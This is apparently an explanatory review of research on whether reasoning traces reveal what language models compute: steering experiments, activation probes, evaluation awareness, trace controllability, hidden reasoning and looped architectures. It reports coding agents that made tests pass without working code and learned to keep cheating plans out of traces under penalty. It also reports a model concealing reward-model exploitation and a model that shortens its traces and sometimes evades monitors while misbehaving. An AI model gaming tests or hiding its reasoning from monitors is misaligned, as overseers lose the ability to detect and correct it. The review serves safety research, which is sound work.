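Researchers have tested whether an early signal affects the outcome by trying to push it in the opposite direction. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to call a tool, such as a search function, in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the models wrote any reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks. This result may partly reflect obvious features of the prompt, since one benchmark includes questions with no tools available.

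The researchers then made a steering vector from activations recorded at that point. At the strongest settings, it reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. A vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision reversed none, so general disruption does not explain the effect.

The traces often contained arguments for the new decision. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model replied that it could not play music. Under steering, its trace acknowledged that the tool only changed the volume, but then contained guesses about what the user might want and the conclusion that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. A reader would see a poor argument leading to a poor decision, with no sign that someone had altered the activations.

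Cox and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they steered their small models towards wrong answers. Some models invented facts, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

These experiments show that a model can write reasons for a decision that something else has imposed. They are weaker evidence that models normally decide first and reason afterwards. Both teams took their steering vectors from the moment before the reasoning began, but kept applying them while the model wrote. The steering could have worked near the end, when the model chose its action, rather than through an early commitment. Steering only the tokens before the trace would be a better test.

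The results may also depend on the type of model. When Cox and colleagues repeated their steering on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, few answers changed, whether they used the probe's direction or a random one. They consider this consistent with their other results, because random steering also had little effect on their larger models. But steering along the probe's direction did affect those larger models. For GPT-OSS 20B, there is little evidence that the direction controls the answer, as would be expected if the probe were detecting information that the model doesn't rely on.

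### The steering vector for empty traces

Cyberey and Evans used steering to investigate the empty traces that DeepSeek's distilled models produce on sensitive subjects. Because the first line break, double or single, decides whether these models reason, the researchers could score each prompt x without generating a whole response:

s(x) = P(double line break | x) − P(single line break | x)

A score of 1 means that the model is certain to leave the trace empty, and −1 means that it is certain to reason. The researchers sorted the prompts into high, low and uncertain scores and recorded the activations at each prompt's last token. They averaged the activations of the high group and the low group separately, giving more weight to prompts with more extreme scores, and subtracted the mean of the uncertain group from each average. They then scaled the two results to the same length and subtracted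 one from the other to get a candidate vector for each layer. Finally, they used a separate set of prompts to find which candidate tracked the score best.

To apply the vector v to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they first removed whatever amount of it the activations already contained, then added a chosen amount λ:

h′ = h − (part of h along v) + λv*

Here v* is the same vector, scaled so that λ = 1 roughly matches the strongest suppression the model shows by itself. At λ = 0, the two kinds of line break were about equally likely. Positive values made an empty trace more likely, and negative values made the model reason.

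When asked what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the model left its trace empty without steering and said it could not answer. At λ = −1.6, it wrote a trace recalling the Tiananmen Square protests, and its answer described the government's use of force and the deaths that followed. The model also wrongly said that the protests began on 4 June, the date of the crackdown. They had started in April.

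When asked for arguments for Taiwan's independence, the model at first gave an empty trace and the official Chinese position. At λ = −0.5 it reasoned, but it wrongly listed Taiwan's ancient ties to China among the arguments for independence. At λ = −1.5 it did argue for independence, but its trace contained the false claim that Taiwan gained international recognition as an independent nation in 1971, the year it lost its seat at the United Nations.

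When the model was asked for code words to get criticism of Xi Jinping past online censors, the trace reopened at λ = −1.5, but the model wrote that the request was concerning and still refused. It attempted an answer only at λ = −2.5. Suppressed reasoning and refusal can therefore occur separately in this model. This fits Rager and colleagues' finding that closing the trace on harmless questions rarely caused a refusal.

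Counts of empty traces show which subjects they occur with. The vector adds a graded measurement, taken before the model writes anything, which was highest on average for sensitive prompts. Changing the activations along the vector also changes whether the model reasons. It is less clear that the vector represents censorship itself. Cyberey and Evans built it from the choice between two kinds of line break, so it may do little more than control that choice. Typing the single line break by hand, as DeepSeek advises, also makes the model reason. Comparing the answers from steering with those from the typed line break would show whether steering does anything more.

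The paper illustrates the effect on answers with selected examples and does not count how often it occurs. Several of the most striking examples also use values of λ beyond −1, outside the range the researchers had matched to the model's own behaviour. The candid answers show what the model can produce under a strong intervention, but their factual mistakes are a reason not to treat them as its hidden beliefs.

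### Concepts that are active but unwritten

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to find it difficult. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They did this for 17 concepts and trained probes to detect each concept in the model's activations.

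The model obeyed the ban every time. But in an early layer, the probes' average score at the last token was 0.67 when the prompt banned the concept and 0.39 when the prompt didn't mention it. With the ban, the score fell in deeper layers, but it stayed high when the model had to include the concept. Overall, concepts were easiest to detect when the prompt asked for them, somewhat harder when it banned them, and much harder when it didn't mention them. The ban therefore did not produce the full human effect, in which suppressing a thought makes it more accessible than it would otherwise be.

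A simple explanation is that the ban itself contains the words "white bear". The researchers tried to avoid this by banning "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" instead, and the concept was still detectable, in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B as well. But that phrase still describes a white bear, so the probes may be detecting that the model understood the instruction. The effect on the models' writing was small. Llama's descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than descriptions written without a ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati say their evidence is correlational and does not establish what the persisting concept does. Their models were not reasoning models, and whether a reasoning model can keep a word out of its trace is a separate question (discussed later).

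Circuit tracing has produced stronger evidence that an unwritten concept can affect an output. In one test by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active before the word had appeared. When the researchers inhibited those features, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom that fits a gallbladder problem.

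They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the programs that score answers during training, and not to disclose this. Features for these biases were active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject. One of the biases favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Inhibiting the features cut the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The biases therefore influenced what the model wrote, although its text did not mention them.

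Safety researchers want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared what models said about being tested with what probes could detect inside them. In every model tested, a probe at the best layer distinguished evaluations from ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.7. Random probes, used as a control, did not. This accuracy is modest, and the probes may be detecting style rather than suspicion, because test questions often differ in style from real requests.

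A newer method translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the description carried more information about the activation. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

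Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. Such descriptions were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method also helped explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts were translated into English but the replies were not.

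The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, the method might name a particular king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the general theme more reliable than the details, and trusted a claim more when it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They have no ground truth for whether the model suspects it is being tested, because nobody can directly observe what the model believes.

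*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) offers a partial way around this problem. It describes a model built to put a meaningless marker in its answer whenever it recognises a test, without ever mentioning the test in words. Researchers can use the marker to identify when their method should detect that recognition. But this model was deliberately built not to mention the test, so a method that works on it could still miss unspoken suspicions that arise in ordinary training.

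## How training and growing ability change what gets written down

How much of a model's reasoning appears in its trace can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra's traces revealed less about the model's misbehaviour than those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's researchers attributed this mostly to growing ability. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes the card at length, argues that the decline is too large for growing ability alone to explain.

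As a model becomes more capable, it may get better at following instructions about what to write in its trace, or it may learn to solve harder problems in its activations without writing anything. Training can also change traces more directly, by rewarding or penalising what they contain.

### Training pressure on the trace

OpenAI tested the effect of direct pressure in its 2025 experiments on coding agents. The agents often cheated, for instance by making the tests pass without writing code that worked, and their traces often mentioned the plan. The researchers had a second model read each trace, and they lowered the agent's reward when it found signs of cheating:

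reward = score on the tests − λ × suspicion(trace)

λ sets the size of the penalty. An agent can reduce the penalty by cheating less or by writing less about cheating, but stopping also loses the points that cheating earns. Under light pressure, the agents became more capable and better behaved. Under heavier pressure, they learned to leave their plans to cheat out of the trace and kept cheating at a significant rate. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi says developers should avoid this kind of training altogether.

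A trace that doesn't mention cheating looks the same whether the agent has stopped cheating or only stopped writing about it. In these experiments, the researchers could tell the difference by inspecting the code. A biased judgement about a job applicant leaves no such evidence, so training pressure on the trace could remove the only sign of the bias.

OpenAI's advice was to leave the trace alone and apply pressure only to the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this is not a complete protection. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking traces too, since one network writes both. The other route is in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. With x for the prompt, c for the trace, a for the answer and R(a) for a reward that depends only on the answer, a standard training step changes the weights in the direction

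∇E[R] = E[ R(a) · ( ∇ log P(c | x) + ∇ log P(a | x, c) ) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The first term in the brackets adjusts the trace, even though the reward does not depend on the trace. If a developer penalises answers that mention the professor in the chemistry example, training will also make traces that mention him rarer, because those traces tend to lead to such answers. The clue can still change the model's choice as much as before.

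The researchers tried one remedy for each route. Their paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that the remedies made traces more monitorable in two of three settings, with task performance as good or better. The developer could block the second route by applying the penalty only to the answer's tokens, but that would not stop good behavior in the answer from spreading to the trace.

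OpenAI has also disclosed that it accidentally graded the traces of some models during reinforcement learning. It investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly accepts this conclusion. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

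Anthropic has reported a similar accident in one of its risk reports, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. The commentary suggests that this may be why Claude models used to be much better than OpenAI's at controlling their traces. This is only a guess, because the two companies' models differ in many other ways. A clean test would train the same model with and without the mistake, then count how often each version's traces mention a planted hint.

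Some pressure on the reasoning may be hard to avoid even without mistakes. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki notes that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between the text it grades and the text it leaves alone.

### Following instructions about the trace

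A model that can control its trace could deliberately leave things out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured this ability, which it calls controllability. The researchers took questions from five established benchmarks and added an instruction about the trace to each, producing more than 13,000 tasks. A model might have to reason only in lower-case letters, avoid certain keywords, or end every sentence with a given word. The score is the share of traces that meet the instruction.

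The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had understood the task. Larger open-weight models scored somewhat higher than smaller ones, though the advantage tapered off. Longer reasoning lowered scores, as did reinforcement learning on mathematics, which cut the score of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, by a factor of more than ten.

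Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would improve control, but most of the gains disappeared when the type of instruction changed. The company found the results reassuring because a model that can't keep its trace in lower case probably can't keep a plan out of it either. But it said it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

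These low rates soon rose. The Astra system card, as quoted in the commentary, compares OpenAI's models on traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

The comparison probably understates the change, because Astra needs fewer tokens for the same work and short traces are easier to control. A simple model shows how much this could matter. If a lapse is equally likely at every point in the trace, and q is the chance of obeying for 1,000 tokens, then

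P(obeys for L tokens) = q^(L / 1,000)

At 500 tokens, this gives 78% for Astra and 40% for Sol. If Astra needed only 500 tokens to solve a problem that takes Sol 1,000, the figures would be 78% and 16%. At 10,000 tokens, even Astra would almost always slip. Real lapses are unlikely to be this regular, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same general pattern. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their traces but still struggle to do it for tens of thousands of words.

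Avoiding a word is also easier than avoiding an idea. A model forbidden to write "bond" can still reason about how strongly two atoms hold together, and a keyword test counts that as success. In the white-bear experiment, Llama-3.1-8B avoided the words but stayed slightly closer to the idea.

Measurements of how close a text stays to an idea depend heavily on the baseline. Any trace about reaction energies will be close in meaning to "bond", because the question is about bonds. To find out whether the ban changed the reasoning, a researcher has to compare traces for the same question with and without the ban. Banning an unrelated word would also help, since any odd instruction may change how a model writes.

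It isn't clear why controllability rose. Tomek Korbak, who was then investigating the question at OpenAI, said that Astra's score had increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The OLMo result had been the opposite, but OLMo was a small model and its reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. In November, an OpenAI study concluded that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on the model and the tasks used in training.

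All these tests measure what a model can do when told to. AISI limits its finding to explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models curate their traces in ordinary use. Astra also seems better at making its traces less revealing than at making them more revealing. Its traces gave away less about cheating when OpenAI asked it to reveal less than when OpenAI asked it to reveal more. But asking it to reveal more did not make its traces more revealing than they normally are, so a developer can't get a fuller trace just by asking for one.

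### Solving problems without writing

Researchers measure the other ability, unwritten reasoning, by making a model answer at once. To put a scale on difficulty, they estimate how long each problem takes a person and fit a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = σ( k · (ln h − ln t) )

Here t is the human time, k is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same function as in the formula for a probe. The model has a 50% chance of succeeding when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon.

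Gould, Ward and colleagues made such estimates in *Think Fast* (2026), using over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks on subjects including mathematics, coding, puzzles and strategic reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a summary of the work by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, reports that the horizon has doubled roughly every year. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. The team's median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

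Astra may have reached 30 minutes within months. AISI tested it on mathematics problems before its release, and the system card reports a result of about 30 minutes. According to 凤凰网's account of AISI's December report, the result was about 40 minutes, the time a strong student in mathematics competitions would need, and no model AISI had tested before exceeded about 6. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 30 would take more than three years.

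AISI warned in the system card that contamination might have inflated its figure, meaning that Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. A model that has memorized an answer can give it without any reasoning, written or unwritten. AISI also had little time for the test.

A separate estimate makes it less likely that contamination explains the whole jump. For *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, members of the *Think Fast* team ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks. OpenAI does not let customers switch Astra's reasoning off, so the researchers chose the low reasoning setting. They told Astra to give its final answer as its first token, and it wrote no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares Astra's accuracy without a trace with GPT-5.5's.

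| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic grid puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

The look-up task is the most informative of these. The model has to look up one item, use the result to look up the next, and so on until it reaches the answer. Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten steps, and it probably didn't do this by remembering published answers. Astra did much worse on grid puzzles, where a solver usually has to try options and backtrack.

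These scores are harder to turn into a single time because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. This left the fitted curve so flat that it could cross the 50% line almost anywhere. The researchers got a horizon of 2.5 hours from the unadjusted results of the 31 short-answer benchmarks. When they added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, they got about 19 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave about 9 minutes. Overall, they judge that the horizon lies between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

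A commenter objected that the imaginary failures contradict the curve fitted to the real data. One of the researchers replied that Astra already fails many shorter puzzles, so it would surely fail some very long tasks, and that the suite needs longer problems. The objection and the reply both seem right. The estimate supports a large increase since GPT-5.5 but can't confirm AISI's number to within a factor of two.

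A 50% horizon can also make Astra sound more reliable than it is. With the 19-minute estimate, the fitted curve gives Astra an 80% chance of success only on problems that take a person about a minute and a half, and about a one-in-three chance on problems that take an hour. Even if Astra can do half an hour of reasoning in its activations, it often fails on problems of that length.

The researchers also found that adding meaningless text to the prompt, the numbers from 1 to 500, raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. Rows of dots had not helped the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. Astra can evidently use the extra tokens for computation. If a model can do the same with words in its own trace, the trace's length is a poor guide to how much of the model's reasoning a person can read there.

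These tests show what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. With a normal reasoning budget, it may still write out steps it could have skipped. Many models did this with planted hints, writing out the decoding even though they could do it without a trace. But because Astra no longer needs to write these steps, training or a simple preference for short traces could remove them with little loss of accuracy.

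### Recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once and then produces the next token. A looped one sends the activations through some of the same layers several times first. With e for the input to the looped layers f and h for the activations, it computes

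hᵢ₊₁ = f(hᵢ, e), repeated r times

A 60-layer network that runs 20 of its layers three times performs as many sequential steps as a 100-layer network but stores only 60 layers of weights. The extra steps happen before the model writes a token, so they leave no text to read. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI used this method for part of the architecture, that it can make models considerably more efficient, and that safety researchers feared it would make people lose the ability to follow an AI agent's reasoning sooner.

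Some early commentators assumed that Astra had stopped reasoning in words. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* infers from his statement that Astra probably makes three or four passes through its layers. A network with half of GPT-4's layers, for example, would reach twice GPT-4's depth in four passes. The deepest looped model in the academic literature, Huginn, used up to 32 loops in training and 64 afterwards.

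Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter and less revealing traces. Looping may well reduce the number of written tokens, but Raschka points out that increasing model size does too. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, according to a Chinese version of the article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. Nobody concluded from this that Sol's reasoning was hidden. A stronger model needs fewer tokens because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

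Making fewer mistakes explains short traces better than it explains the rise in unwritten reasoning. A model that makes fewer mistakes still has to carry out the steps, and Astra can do many more steps without writing them down than GPT-5.5 could. Looping is an obvious candidate for part of that gain, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it is a large part, because OpenAI has not published the number of loops or the results of a comparable model without them.

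The commentary on the system card accepts that Astra loops only a little, but says the architecture must contribute something and that OpenAI should look for causes besides general ability. A developer could reverse a design choice, but if ability alone is the cause, traces will keep getting less informative as models improve.

Many researchers worry less about Astra than about what comes after it. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *Think Fast*, warned that the natural next step would be scaling up looping until a model reasons almost entirely in its activations. In the discussion of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, one participant argued that a looped model is no worse than an ordinary one that performs the same number of steps in a row. Another agreed but was still more concerned about looping, because adding layers to an ordinary model makes it slower and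 more expensive to train, which limits how many layers developers will add. Huginn's jump from 32 loops to 64 after training suggests this limit is weaker for a looped model.

### Better prediction and less writing

OpenAI's November study supports parts of both accounts. It found that some changes of architecture improve unwritten reasoning, and so does lower perplexity in the base model (the model before it learns to reason or to follow instructions). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

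perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A model has a perplexity of 8 if it always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, and a perplexity of 1 if it predicts perfectly. Lowering perplexity plausibly requires more computation inside the network, because much published text gives a result without the working. To predict the number that follows "the answer is" in such text, a model has to work out the number at that point, without writing down the steps.

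draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading company to publish the relationship between perplexity and unwritten reasoning for its models. The link is a correlation across models that also differ in size, data and computing power, so it doesn't prove that perplexity itself is the cause. For a reader of traces this may not matter much. Low perplexity is the main goal of the first stage of training, and a company would have to build a worse model to avoid it.

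OpenAI concluded from two rough indicators, controllability and unwritten reasoning, that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as it builds more intelligent systems. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier Gemini models, according to 凤凰网. The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties relevant to monitoring are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A decline at more than one company is hard to attribute entirely to one model's architecture.

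### How much traces still reveal

OpenAI had begun to measure monitorability directly in December 2025, with OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) and the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*. In these tests a second model reads the trace and tries to detect some fact about the first model's behaviour. Some tests change the prompt, as a hint test does, and ask whether the trace reveals the effect. Others ask how the model reached its answer, or whether its output has a certain property, such as a planted fault. The score is the product of two rates:

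monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 0. One that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. METR's monitor for clues would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

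By this measure, most of the leading models of late 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used then. Giving a weak monitor more time to reason about a strong model's trace also improved monitoring. These results are the best quantitative case for reading traces, but they come from models that were much worse than Astra at controlling their traces and at reasoning without them.

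In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, a group of around forty authors from companies including OpenAI and Google (TNW, 2026), argued that hard tasks force a model to write some of its reasoning in words, which creates a real but fragile opportunity to catch misbehaviour. They said it could be lost if, for example, developers put direct pressure on traces or adopted architectures that reason in activations. They urged developers to measure monitorability and consider it when choosing how to train and release a model. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called readable reasoning lucky, because ten years earlier researchers had expected to build agents whose thinking they could not inspect at all.

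Astra's results narrow that argument without refuting it. In the system card's tests, the decline appeared mainly in certain areas, including destructive actions and health questions, while traces on other tests stayed almost fully revealing. According to the commentary, many of the affected tests involve reasoning that someone might hold against the model. The commentary also describes a simpler pattern: traces reveal less on tasks that don't require written reasoning. The two patterns overlap, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether Astra omits reasoning because it would look bad or because it doesn't need to write it down. One result favours the first explanation. When Astra knows that a monitor reads its trace, it shortens the trace disproportionately on tasks where it is misbehaving, and it sometimes evades the monitor.

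Astra still writes out the steps in its trace when it can't do the work in its activations. OpenAI gave it extra mathematics problems to solve secretly alongside its main task, and a monitor that saw both the trace and the actions always found signs of the hidden work. OpenAI reports no evidence that the model can conceal reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

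*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes the inference. A model might write out harmless parts of a calculation but leave out their purpose, just as someone plotting a revolution could keep useful notes on train times, even in a notebook the secret police will read, if the notes never mention the revolution. The mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because its monitor was checking for the calculation itself, and the kind of calculation was known in advance.

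Astra makes less difference for small influences, such as the professor's clue, a restricted topic or the name on a CV, because these could already affect an answer without any written steps. Readers lose the most checkable working on problems that take a person between a few minutes and an hour. In early 2026, a model had to write out most of the working for such a problem, and a reader could check it, but Astra can sometimes give the answer without written working.

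Developers could recover some of this by using more computation. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model with more reasoning can match a larger one with less, and that its trace reveals more, although it uses more computation in total. Customers pay for reasoning tokens, so most have a reason to choose the model that writes less. The Frontier Model Forum likewise lists commercial pressure among the things that could stop traces from showing how a model reasons. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said what that limit is.
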